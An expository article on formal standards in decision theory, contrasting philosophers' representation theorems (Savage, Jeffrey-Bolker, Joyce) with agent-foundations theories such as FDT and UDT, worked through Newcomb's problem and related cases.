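# Standards of formal rigor in philosophical decision theory and agent-foundations research

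## Decision theories and the two communities that formalize them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain what each option will lead to. Its formal versions go back to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and academic philosophers have argued about its foundations for decades. From about 2009, a second group took up the same problems on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence. Their field, agent foundations, is mathematical research on idealized reasoning and choice by agents that are themselves computations in the world they reason about. The two groups share most of their examples and much of their notation, but each finds the other's formal claims underspecified.

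### Acts, states and expected utility

The acts in a decision problem are the agent's options. The states are the ways the world might be that bear on how those options turn out, listed so that exactly one of them is true. An act and a state together fix an outcome: to study for an exam and pass it is one outcome, to pass without studying another. The agent has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each state, and a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

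EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A & S), summed over all the states S.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the formula needs the word "if". A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on his chance of passing.

Conditional probability lets the chance of a state vary with the act. P(S | A), which equals P(S & A) divided by P(A), measures how likely S is on the evidence that A is true. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses this probability to rank acts by their expected utility conditional on being performed. But an act can be evidence for a state without influencing it, just as someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads learns something about the next toss without affecting it. Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore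 ranks acts by the expected utility of what they would cause. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested one way to do this, which was to replace the conditional probability with the probability that S would obtain if A were performed. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978, and Brian Skyrms and Lewis soon offered versions that include the facts about causal influence in the states themselves.

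Either reading gives the student the same answer, because studying raises his chance of passing and is also evidence that he will pass.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick published the standard case in which the two readings disagree, naming it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands before a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% correct predictions put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and otherwise put nothing in it. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

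| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT asks how likely the box is to be full given each choice. If she takes one box, it is full with probability 0.99; if she takes both, with probability 0.01. So:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

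She takes one box. The calculation assumes the predictor is 99% accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, which a 99% overall record does not guarantee. If 99% of people took both boxes, a predictor who always predicted two-boxing would have the same record, and anyone who took one box would find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by giving the predictor's accuracy a single probability that does not vary with the act. The accuracy can be far lower than 99%, because one-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility whenever it exceeds 50.05%, so a predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough to produce the conflict.

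A follower of CDT notes that nothing she does now can change what is in the box. Let p be her credence that it is full. That credence is the same for both acts, so:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

In Newcomb's problem, the expected value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever the probability p that the opaque box holds $1,000,000. At p = 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000; at p = 0.01, they are worth $10,000 and $11,000. Philosophers say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays more in every state. Causal decision theorists concede that one-boxers usually leave richer. They usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that each rich one-boxer could have taken another $1,000.

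### Choosing an output, choosing a policy

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as a rival to both CDT and EDT, ranks the possible outputs of an agent's decision function by what would hold if the function gave each output. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a model of how the agent decides, so supposing a different output means supposing a different prediction too. FDT therefore gives the same values as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and the agent takes one box.

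FDT and EDT lead to different choices in the smoking lesion, a case from Skyrms. In its imaginary world, smoking does no harm, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An agent who follows EDT abstains, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An agent who follows FDT or CDT smokes. The FDT agent does so because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so she has no reason to think it would be absent if her decision function gave another output. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between two systems that compute the same function subjunctive dependence, and they define FDT by analogy, saying that it is to subjunctive dependence as CDT is to causal dependence.

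Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory (UDT), though not yet under that name, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). UDT picks the policy, meaning a complete plan of what to do on each possible observation, that has the highest expected utility by the agent's prior, before it updates on observations. One of Dai's examples is the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. An agent with $100 faces a fair coin toss. On heads, a predictor asks her for the $100. On tails, the predictor pays her $10,000 if she would have handed over the money on heads. If the predictor never errs, an agent whose policy is to pay ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent who refuses ends with $100 either way. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so followers of EDT and CDT refuse, but a follower of UDT pays.

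*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) defines UDT as an algorithm. The agent computes the expected utility EU(f) of implementing each possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, lets f* be the mapping with the highest value, and returns f*(X) on receiving input X. Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately, and he later found that it could fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such a failure. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless her choice matches the one she would have made had the coin landed the other way. If her prior leads her to expect that she would have picked $10 in the other case, the first version can pick $10 in this one. An agent who chooses the whole mapping at once always gets $20.

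### Where each community publishes, and what it asks

Philosophers publish on decision theory in refereed journals and with university presses. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of Newcomb's problem, cites work from *The Journal of Philosophy*, *Philosophical Review*, *Analysis*, *Synthese* and Cambridge University Press volumes. It cites *Functional Decision Theory* as a preprint.

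Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, refereed that paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors, who had already seen one round of major revisions, rejected it. Unusually for a referee, Schwarz published his objections, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He wrote that a paper in his field should make a significant point, write it clearly, place it correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first requirement, though a few more rounds of revision might have fixed the rest. He also denied that the authors' being outsiders affected the decision, and said that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

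Agent-foundations research developed on a forum, LessWrong. According to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Yudkowsky started it in February 2009, and it became the main place for discussing updateless decision theory and Yudkowsky's related timeless decision theory. Dai's post appeared there that August. Dai said he wrote it because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish the timeless theory soon, and one commenter complained that people were citing that theory as if it existed before Yudkowsky had released it. Writers could share ideas quickly on the forum and get corrections from readers, but a newcomer might have to piece a theory together from posts and comments.

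The two groups also start from different questions. Philosophers mostly ask which acts are rational given an agent's beliefs and desires, and they take the agent's situation as given. Agent-foundations researchers ask what procedure someone could build and what they could prove about its behaviour. Dai's post begins by asking the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code S and an input X and must return an output. He notes that "run S" is not an answer, because the question is what S should be. Some researchers write agents as programs that search for proofs about their own outputs.

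A person can, without contradiction, give different answers to the questions of which disposition to cultivate and which act to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows that a causal decision theorist may think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to actually take one box. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, compares this to chess, where the standard of success is checkmate but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He reads FDT as a proposed procedure to follow and CDT and EDT as standards for the rightness of acts, so he finds it odd to treat them as rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division. They hold that the correct theory of choice should endorse its own use, and they object that a follower of CDT who could rewrite herself would stop following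 it in future dilemmas.

Members of both communities disagree about what decision theory is for. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues in *The End of Decision Theory* that the theory describes how a certain idealized decider decides, which helps explain real behaviour, and that it does not aim to tell anyone how to decide. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post of July 2026, recommends treating the forum's theories as an account of something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration it places outside decision theory.

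### Four things "underspecified" can mean

When one of these groups calls a theory imprecise, it may mean that a term is undefined, that nobody has derived the theory from axioms, that the theory gives no computation anyone could run, or that it gives no determinate verdict on some case. The following sections discuss which of these each charge involves.

Both communities use undefined terms. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes a mathematical sentence, which may well be false, and adjusts the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which it is true, but they wrote that it was not clear how to define one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) objects that decision theorists in general use causal diagrams as aids to thought without treating them as formal mathematical objects, so the scope of any conclusion drawn from them is uncertain.

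The demand for axioms comes mainly from philosophers, who look for a representation theorem. Such a theorem proves that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility for some probability and utility function. Schwarz wanted to know which of CDT's norms of preference the defenders of FDT reject, and he would have liked a representation theorem for FDT, though he considered it optional. A theory can be stated exactly without such a foundation, as McAllister's algorithm is. Dai's algorithm also lacks one. It assumes that maximizing expected utility is the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty, and Dai asked readers to treat that assumption as a placeholder.

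A philosopher's formula usually takes the agent's credences as given, but anyone who wants to build the agent has to say where they come from. That is hard when some of them concern the agent's own choice. Suppose a follower of EDT is already certain that she will take both boxes. Then P(one box) is 0, and the standard definition of P(full | one box) requires dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such an agent must two-box because one-boxing is excluded from the comparison. Schwarz replies that many writers on probability deny that conditional probabilities are undefined in such cases. Even if he is right, somebody still has to supply the number. Agent-foundations research has the same problem. Dai's algorithm calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what would follow from each output, and he left open how to write it.

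Finally, a theory may give no verdict on what to do. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. He argues that without an account of subjunctive dependence, nothing settles whether this prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision, or what FDT implies even in versions of its own central example. An undefined term does not always prevent a verdict. In the standard Newcomb case, Yudkowsky and Soares reach one without their operator by starting from a diagram that already shows what depends on the function's output.

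Sometimes the decision problem itself may be underspecified. Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill on the same page, proposed that anyone who states a decision problem should also precisely specify a way of predictably putting agents into it. He claimed that in single-player games with a fully described tree of moves and chances, UDT does best in the exact sense that it has the highest expected value by its own prior. He did not extend the claim to games with several players or to uncertainty about mathematics.

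## Axioms on preference and representation theorems as the philosophers' standard

When Schwarz asked which of CDT's norms of preference the defenders of FDT reject, he assumed that a decision theory comes with such norms. Philosophers have good reason to expect them. The instruction to maximize expected utility refers to probabilities and utilities, which nobody can observe directly, and someone who doubts the instruction has no obvious way to start evaluating it. A representation theorem replaces the instruction with several conditions on preference, each simple enough to accept or reject separately. In "A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory", a chapter of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) holds that a decision theory is incomplete until someone has proved such a theorem for it.

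### Savage's acts and postulates

Ramsey had sketched a system of this kind, but Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, credit the statistician Leonard Savage with making the approach prominent. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, revised from the 1954 edition) starts with a set of states of the world and a set of consequences, where a consequence is anything that may happen to the person acting. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act.

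His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

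The scheme can also handle more complicated cases. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, there are four states instead of two. If a spoiled omelet would lead to a further choice about breakfast, each act must also specify that choice, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong". Savage therefore treats the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, as UDT does.

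The person ranks all acts by preference, and seven postulates constrain the ranking. In plain words:

- P1: The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- P2: If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are.
- P3: Learning that an event has occurred never changes the ranking of consequences, unless the person regards the event as virtually impossible.
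- P4: If the person would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize.
- P5: At least one consequence is better than another.
- P6: If one act is better than another, the person can divide the world into finitely many events so small that changing either act's consequence in any one of them, to anything at all, leaves the preference as it was.
- P7: If an act is no better than every single consequence that a second act might have, it is no better than the second act.

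P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many consequences. P2 comes from what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. He illustrates it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without knowing. Apart from P1, Savage knew of no principle outside logic that people accept as readily as the sure-thing principle.

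### Reading probabilities off bets

The postulates do not mention probability. Savage defines it from preferences between bets, and his illustration is again about eggs. A person is about to open two of them, one brown and one white. Someone offers her a dollar if she names one that turns out to be good, and will replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that only the dollar depends on her answer. She is choosing between these two acts:

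| | Both good | Only brown good | Only white good | Neither good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on brown | $1 | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on white | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0 |

If she bets on brown, Savage counts it as more probable for her that the brown egg is good. The two bets agree in the first and last columns, so P2 makes those columns irrelevant, and her choice reflects only how she compares the middle two. P4 ensures that she would make the same choice whether the prize were a penny or a thousand dollars. Without it, the bets could reveal a different order of probability for each prize.

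To get a numerical probability, she can compare bets on the egg with bets on coin tosses. Suppose she regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses as equally probable. Suppose also that she would rather bet on the brown egg being good than on a list of 870 of those sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 880 than on the egg. Her probability that the brown egg is good then lies between 870/1,024 and 880/1,024 (about 0.850 and 0.859), and more tosses would narrow the range. Savage's proof generalizes this method. For each number n, Savage divides the world into n events of nearly equal probability and finds the largest number k of them whose union is no more probable than the event in question. The event's probability is the limit of k/n as n grows. P6 guarantees that the divisions exist.

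Savage shows that once the person has probabilities, her preference between two acts with finitely many consequences depends only on how probable each act makes each consequence. He then follows von Neumann and Morgenstern in deriving utilities. If a consequence lies between a better and a worse one, there is exactly one probability at which she is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that gives the better one with that probability and the worse one otherwise. Let the six-egg omelet have utility 1 and the loss of everything utility 0. If the cook is indifferent between a five-egg omelet and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the six-egg omelet and a 0.2 chance of losing everything, the five-egg omelet has utility 0.8.

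Suppose the same method gives 0.95 for a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, 0.75 for a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, and 0.78 for a five-egg omelet with a good egg wasted. With a probability of 0.85 that the sixth egg is good, the acts come out as follows:

- bowl: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85
- saucer: 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.92
- throw away: 0.85 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.783

The theorem guarantees that anyone who satisfies the postulates ranks acts in this way, for exactly one probability function. The utility function is fixed except for its zero point and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

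Savage thought the postulates could serve as a crude theory of how people behave, but he mainly wanted them as a test of consistency for his own decisions. He imagined someone who says that he seldom makes mistakes in logic, but that the postulates offend his taste. Savage admitted that he could not really refute this person and could only report his own experience. When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much the same discomfort as when he caught himself in a contradiction, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. So the theorem gives the rule of maximizing expected utility whatever authority the postulates have, but that authority rests on how the postulates strike a person who considers them.

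### Preferences among propositions

In Savage's theory, the expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × U(f(s)). The probability of a state does not vary with the act. The student who saw no point in studying therefore applied the formula correctly but chose his states badly, an error that the seven postulates do not identify.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed this difficulty in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by dropping the division into acts, states and consequences. In his theory all three are propositions, and the person ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. An act is a proposition that she can make true. Its value, which Jeffrey called desirability, is

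V(A) = Σ V(A & S) × P(S | A), summed over all the states S.

This is the formula of EDT. Suppose the student values passing at 100 and studying at −10, and passes with probability 0.9 if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. Then studying has desirability 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has 0.3 × 100 = 30. Any other way of dividing up the states would give the same two values, so he no longer has to find the right one before he calculates.

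The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. Its main idea is that learning that one of two incompatible propositions is true can be no better than learning the better one and no worse than learning the worse one. Where it falls between them depends on their probabilities. Suppose X and Y each have desirability 10 for a person, and each is incompatible with Z, which has desirability 0. If P(X) is 0.3, P(Y) is 0.2 and P(Z) is 0.1, then "X or Z" has desirability 10 × 0.3/0.4 = 7.5, and "Y or Z" has 10 × 0.2/0.3, about 6.7. So if she prefers "X or Z" to "Y or Z", we can infer, without using bets or prizes, that she regards X as more probable than Y.

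Bolker's theorem fixes the probabilities less tightly than Savage's. Let a proposition that is certain to be true have desirability 0, and choose a small number c. For every proposition X, define a new probability and a new desirability:

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X)).

By the desirability formula, P(X) × V(X) adds up over incompatible propositions just as probability does. So P′ adds up too, and it still gives the certain proposition probability 1. V′ obeys the desirability formula with P′ in place of P, and it ranks every proposition as V did, because v/(1 + cv) rises whenever v rises. For example, suppose X and its negation each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1. Setting c to 0.5 gives X a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, and gives its negation 0.25 and −2. The person's preferences fit both descriptions equally well, although she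 finds X as likely as its negation in one and three times as likely in the other. The only limit on c is that 1 + cV(X) must stay positive for every X. This forces c to be 0 only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Joyce removes this indeterminacy by adding a second ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are. In the example, knowing whether she thinks X more likely than its negation is enough. This means giving up Savage's project of defining belief through choice, which Joyce is willing to do because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire.

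### What an act would cause, defined

Causal decision theorists need something else in place of P(S | A), and philosophers have defined the replacement in several ways.

Gibbard and Harper use a conditional, written A □→ S and read "if A were performed, S would be the case". The expected utility of A is the sum over states S of P(A □→ S) × U(A & S). In Newcomb's problem, the box's contents are already fixed, so "if I took one box, it would be full" is true exactly when the box is full, and the two have the same probability.

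Lewis and Skyrms put the causal facts into the states. Lewis called such a state a dependency hypothesis, meaning a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Exactly one such hypothesis K is true, and no act can change which one. The agent works out an act's value under each K and weights the results by her unconditional probabilities:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(S | A & K) × U(A & S), summed over every K and, inside it, every S.

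The smoking lesion problem illustrates the difference between EDT and the formula of Lewis and Skyrms. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, and that cancer has probability 0.9 with the lesion and 0.05 without it. Let the lesion have probability 0.3 overall, 0.6 among people who smoke and 0.1 among those who do not. EDT uses the probability of the lesion given each act, so smoking is worth 1 − 100 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = −55 and abstaining is worth −13.5. The formula of Lewis and Skyrms uses the overall probability of 0.3 for both acts, so smoking is worth −29.5 and abstaining −30.5, a difference equal to the value of smoking itself.

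A third approach applies the definition to whole possible worlds. *Decision and foreknowledge* uses a function, standardly called an imaging function, that takes an act A and a world w and returns the probability of each world that might result if the agent performed A in w. The function must assign all of that probability to worlds where she performs A. To suppose A causally, the agent redistributes her credence in each world according to the function. Ordinary conditional probability instead discards the worlds where A is false and scales up the others. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is as likely to take one box as two, and that the predictor is 99% accurate.

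| World | Credence | Conditional on taking one box | Imaged on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging maps the world where she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty to the world where she takes only the opaque box and finds it empty, because her choice does not affect the contents.

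These definitions specify exactly what the agent does with a causal judgment once she has it, but each leaves its starting point unexplained, whether that is the truth of a conditional, the list of dependency hypotheses or the imaging function. Philosophers argue about those starting points separately. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) calls the imaging version that Joyce advocates objectionable on independent grounds, and *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions* (Elstein and Williams 2014) proposes that conditional chance should govern counterfactual supposition.

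### One theorem for both theories

Gibbard gave causal decision theory its first axiomatic foundation by using Savage's theorem. He added the conditions that the agent is certain, given any state, what good and bad consequences each act would have, and that she is certain her acts do not influence which state obtains. Under these conditions, Savage's expected utility equals causal expected utility. Brad Armendt instead used a theorem of Peter Fishburn's, in which the agent ranks acts on the hypothesis that some condition holds.

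Joyce thought both men had also inherited the weaknesses of their sources. Fishburn's theorem requires that, for any two events, there be some act that the agent prefers conditional on the first event to the same act conditional on the second. Joyce supposes that the first event is an asteroid destroying all life within five minutes and the second is a thousand years of worldwide peace and prosperity. He concludes that no act meets the requirement in this case.

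His own theorem builds on Bolker's. Its basic notion is a probability under a supposition, written P(X ‖ C) and read "the probability of X on the supposition that C". Joyce requires three things of it:

- Coherence: for each C, the function P(· ‖ C) obeys the laws of probability.
- Certainty: P(C ‖ C) = 1.
- Regularity: P(X ‖ C) is at least as great as P(X & C).

The third condition means that supposing C never takes probability away from the worlds where C was already true. Conditional probability and imaging both satisfy all three conditions. For the agent in the table, regularity requires P(full ‖ one box) to be at least 0.495 and P(empty ‖ one box) to be at least 0.005, so P(full ‖ one box) can be anything from 0.495 to 0.995. By the same reasoning, P(full ‖ two boxes) can be anything from 0.005 to 0.505. The conditions therefore allow the agent to take either one box or two.

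The agent in Joyce's theorem ranks propositions by how likely and by how desirable they are under suppositions. Joyce first holds a single supposition C fixed and treats the agent as an ordinary one who believes C. She must be as rational under the supposition as without it, and supposing something she is already certain of must change nothing. A version of Bolker's theorem then gives probabilities and desirabilities for each supposition separately. Desirabilities under C are not yet comparable with those under another supposition D, because each set has its own zero and unit.

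Joyce joins the utility scales for two suppositions, C and D, by finding two propositions under C that the agent ranks equally with two propositions under D. Two matched points suffice to convert one scale into the other, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for thermometers. If the points are 10 units apart under C and 5 under D, one unit under D equals two under C. One axiom requires that a chain of such overlaps connect any two suppositions, and another requires the likelihood and desirability rankings to agree wherever both constrain the same ratio of probabilities. The result is a single probability function for suppositions and a single utility scale, unique except for its unit and zero.

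One gets EDT by adding a condition on the likelihood ranking that makes P(X ‖ C) the conditional probability, and CDT by adding whatever conditions make the ranking express the agent's causal beliefs. Joyce concludes that the two theories agree about what value is and disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should assess her acts. To get FDT in the same way, its defenders would have to produce a supposition that meets his conditions, and whether there is one remains a separate question.

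The theorem also bears on the case Schwarz disputed with Yudkowsky and Soares, in which the agent is certain that she will take both boxes. Joyce grants that this case is a problem for Jeffrey's theory, because an agent who is sure of what she will do must give the same desirability to every act she has ruled out, and so cannot say which was second best. He instead uses functions that treat conditional probability as basic, which can give P(S | B) a value even when P(B) is 0. Joyce's theorem provides for these functions, unlike Bolker's. The value still comes from the agent, who must already have a view about how likely the box is to be full on the supposition that she takes only one.

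### Doubts about the theorems

Some philosophers who value precision doubt that these results are as important as Joyce thinks. The most technical complaint concerns Savage's constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Savage needs them to define preferences among consequences, and his theory includes every function from states to consequences. One consequence in the omelet table is a five-egg omelet with a good egg wasted, so the corresponding constant act wastes a good egg even in the state where that egg is rotten. Joyce argues that a theory should not depend on preferences over prospects that a reasonable agent may regard as impossible.

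Savage could avoid the absurdity by describing consequences more coarsely, but then P3 seems to fail. He considers a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was not near water. Savage replies that the real consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket, rather than owning a suit. This saves P3 but commits the person to having a preference about a refreshing swim at a picnic with no water nearby.

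Savage's claim that the probability is unique faces a related difficulty. Suppose that someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it stays dry. On Savage's reading, she thinks rain and dry weather equally probable. But she might instead give rain a probability of 2/3 and dry weather 1/3, and value money twice as much when it is dry. The two bets would then have the same expected value, so she would still be indifferent, and the two readings also predict the same choices among all other bets. Savage gets a unique probability by assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every state, and her choices cannot show whether that assumption is true of her.

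Joyce's theorem avoids constant acts but keeps other strong assumptions. The agent must be able to compare everything and to divide any proposition that is not virtually impossible into less probable ones without end. Joyce admits that real agents do not have such complete rankings, but he defends the assumptions as requirements that an agent's incomplete ranking can be extended to a complete one without breaking the other axioms. He thinks constant acts have no similar defence. Savage had considered allowing incomparable acts and guessed that it would be fruitless, though he said that only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the matter.

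The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a more general problem in 2000. As *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* recounts it, whenever a person's preferences fit expected utility with probabilistic credences, they also fit some other rule with credences that break the laws of probability. For example, the person's degree of belief in each event X could be b(X) = 9P(X) + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. The person could then rate an act by summing b(s) × U(s) over all states s, where U(s) is the utility of the act's outcome in s, and subtracting the sum of the utilities. This rating is always nine times the act's expected utility, so it leads to the same choices. But b does not add up as a probability should, since two incompatible events with b-values of 4 and 5 have a union with a b-value of 8 rather than 9.

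If nothing about belief matters except the choices it leads to, b is plausibly just P in different units. But if there is a fact about whether someone is twice as confident of one thing as of another, the two functions give different answers. For example, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 have a ratio of 2 to 1, but the corresponding b-values are 4.6 and 2.8. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* therefore tries to work out when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing.

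Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject using the theorems to say what degrees of belief and utilities are, or to justify the norms that a person should have probabilistic degrees of belief and maximize expected utility. The justification has a gap. If a rational person's preferences must satisfy Savage's postulates, then some probability function and some utility function fit her preferences. But it doesn't follow that the probability function describes what she believes, or therefore that her beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

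The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that a person's preferences might satisfy the postulates and have little to do with her beliefs and desires, but reply that the expected-utility reading is still probably the best explanation of preferences that fit it. This is a reasonable defence of the first of the uses that Meacham and Weisberg reject. It helps less with the second, because a good explanation of why someone has certain preferences is not a reason why she ought to have the beliefs behind them. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, had already given the theory a more modest role. He holds that an expected-utility analysis of a decision is an argument by analogy with a gambler in a pure game of chance, which may or may not be convincing in a given case.

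### Starting from probability instead

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, reverses Savage's order by deriving preferences from probabilities, so he does not need to show that a function constructed from preferences matches what the agent believes. To justify the probabilities he points to Joyce's 1998 argument, which appeals to the accuracy of beliefs and makes no use of action. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will not. Her inaccuracy can be measured by adding the squared distances of her credences from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. If it rains she scores 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, and if it stays dry she scores 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 she would have scored 0.32 and 0.72, which is more accurate in both cases.

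Easwaran starts with dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer an act that is better in every state. He then adds conditions under which she should be indifferent between acts. One such condition might be that she should not care which of two equally probable events she bets on. She should then prefer a bet on an event of probability 0.6 to a bet for the same prize on an event of probability 0.5. The 0.6 event contains a smaller event of probability 0.5, and a bet on that smaller event is as good as the second bet. The bet on the whole 0.6 event is better because it also pays in other states. This argument derives preferences from probabilities, the reverse of Savage's approach.

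Dominance can also rank some options that expected utility cannot. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, each possible ending adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Adding a dollar to every prize leaves it infinite, so expected utility does not distinguish the two games. The version with the extra dollar is better in every state, so Easwaran's theory can rank it higher.

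Easwaran concedes in his abstract that his assumptions are about as strong as the classical ones, but claims that someone who prefers slightly weaker assumptions can adopt them without having to prove a new theorem. *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* challenges the accuracy argument's claim, which it attributes to both Joyce and Easwaran, that one can justify the laws of probability while assuming nothing about preference beyond dominance. Even so, a philosopher who accepts Easwaran's approach could demand exact principles from a new decision theory without demanding a representation theorem. Schwarz had asked only for exact principles and called a theorem for FDT optional.

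### What the theorems do not settle

Savage was explicit about his idealizations, so his book is also a good guide to what a representation theorem leaves out. His postulates do not specify where probabilities should come from. He held that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of belief, and he doubted that further principles would bring them into agreement. A cook who gives the sixth egg a 0.001 chance of being good can satisfy all seven postulates as well as one who gives it 0.999. Joyce's axioms similarly determine the one function that fits an agent's judgments about what is likely under each supposition, but they do not supply those judgments.

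The theorems also don't describe a calculation that anyone could carry out. Savage's person ranks infinitely many acts and cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that logic can decide. Savage lists the decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be unsure of, then notes that a perfectly logical person could state the ten-thousandth digit on demand. He suspected that no fully formal theory could assign probabilities to mathematical conjectures, though in the second edition he added a reference to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had argued in 1967 that such a theory might be possible.

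Thinking also takes the ideal person no time or effort. Savage knew that this was far from true of complicated decisions, and that it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act the person must decide whether to perform. He had not explored the idea carefully, but he suspected that any attempt to formalize it would lead to an endless regress.

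## Agents written as programs that search for proofs

Savage's ideal person can state any digit of π on demand, but his theory does not describe how she works it out. Agent-foundations researchers think a theory of choice should describe this. They judge whether people understand a concept by whether those people could write it as a program. The program may use any amount of computation, even more than any computer will ever provide, but it may not rely on a judgment that the programmer cannot spell out.

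### Why a program, and why an impossible one

Soares defends the test in *MIRI's Approach* with an example from chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess, must have a person inside. He was right, but he reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while moves in chess do not. In 1950, Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible continuations. No computer can finish that search, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 46 years later. But practical chess programs still rely on game trees and backtracking, and Soares thinks that someone without those ideas was not ready to write one.

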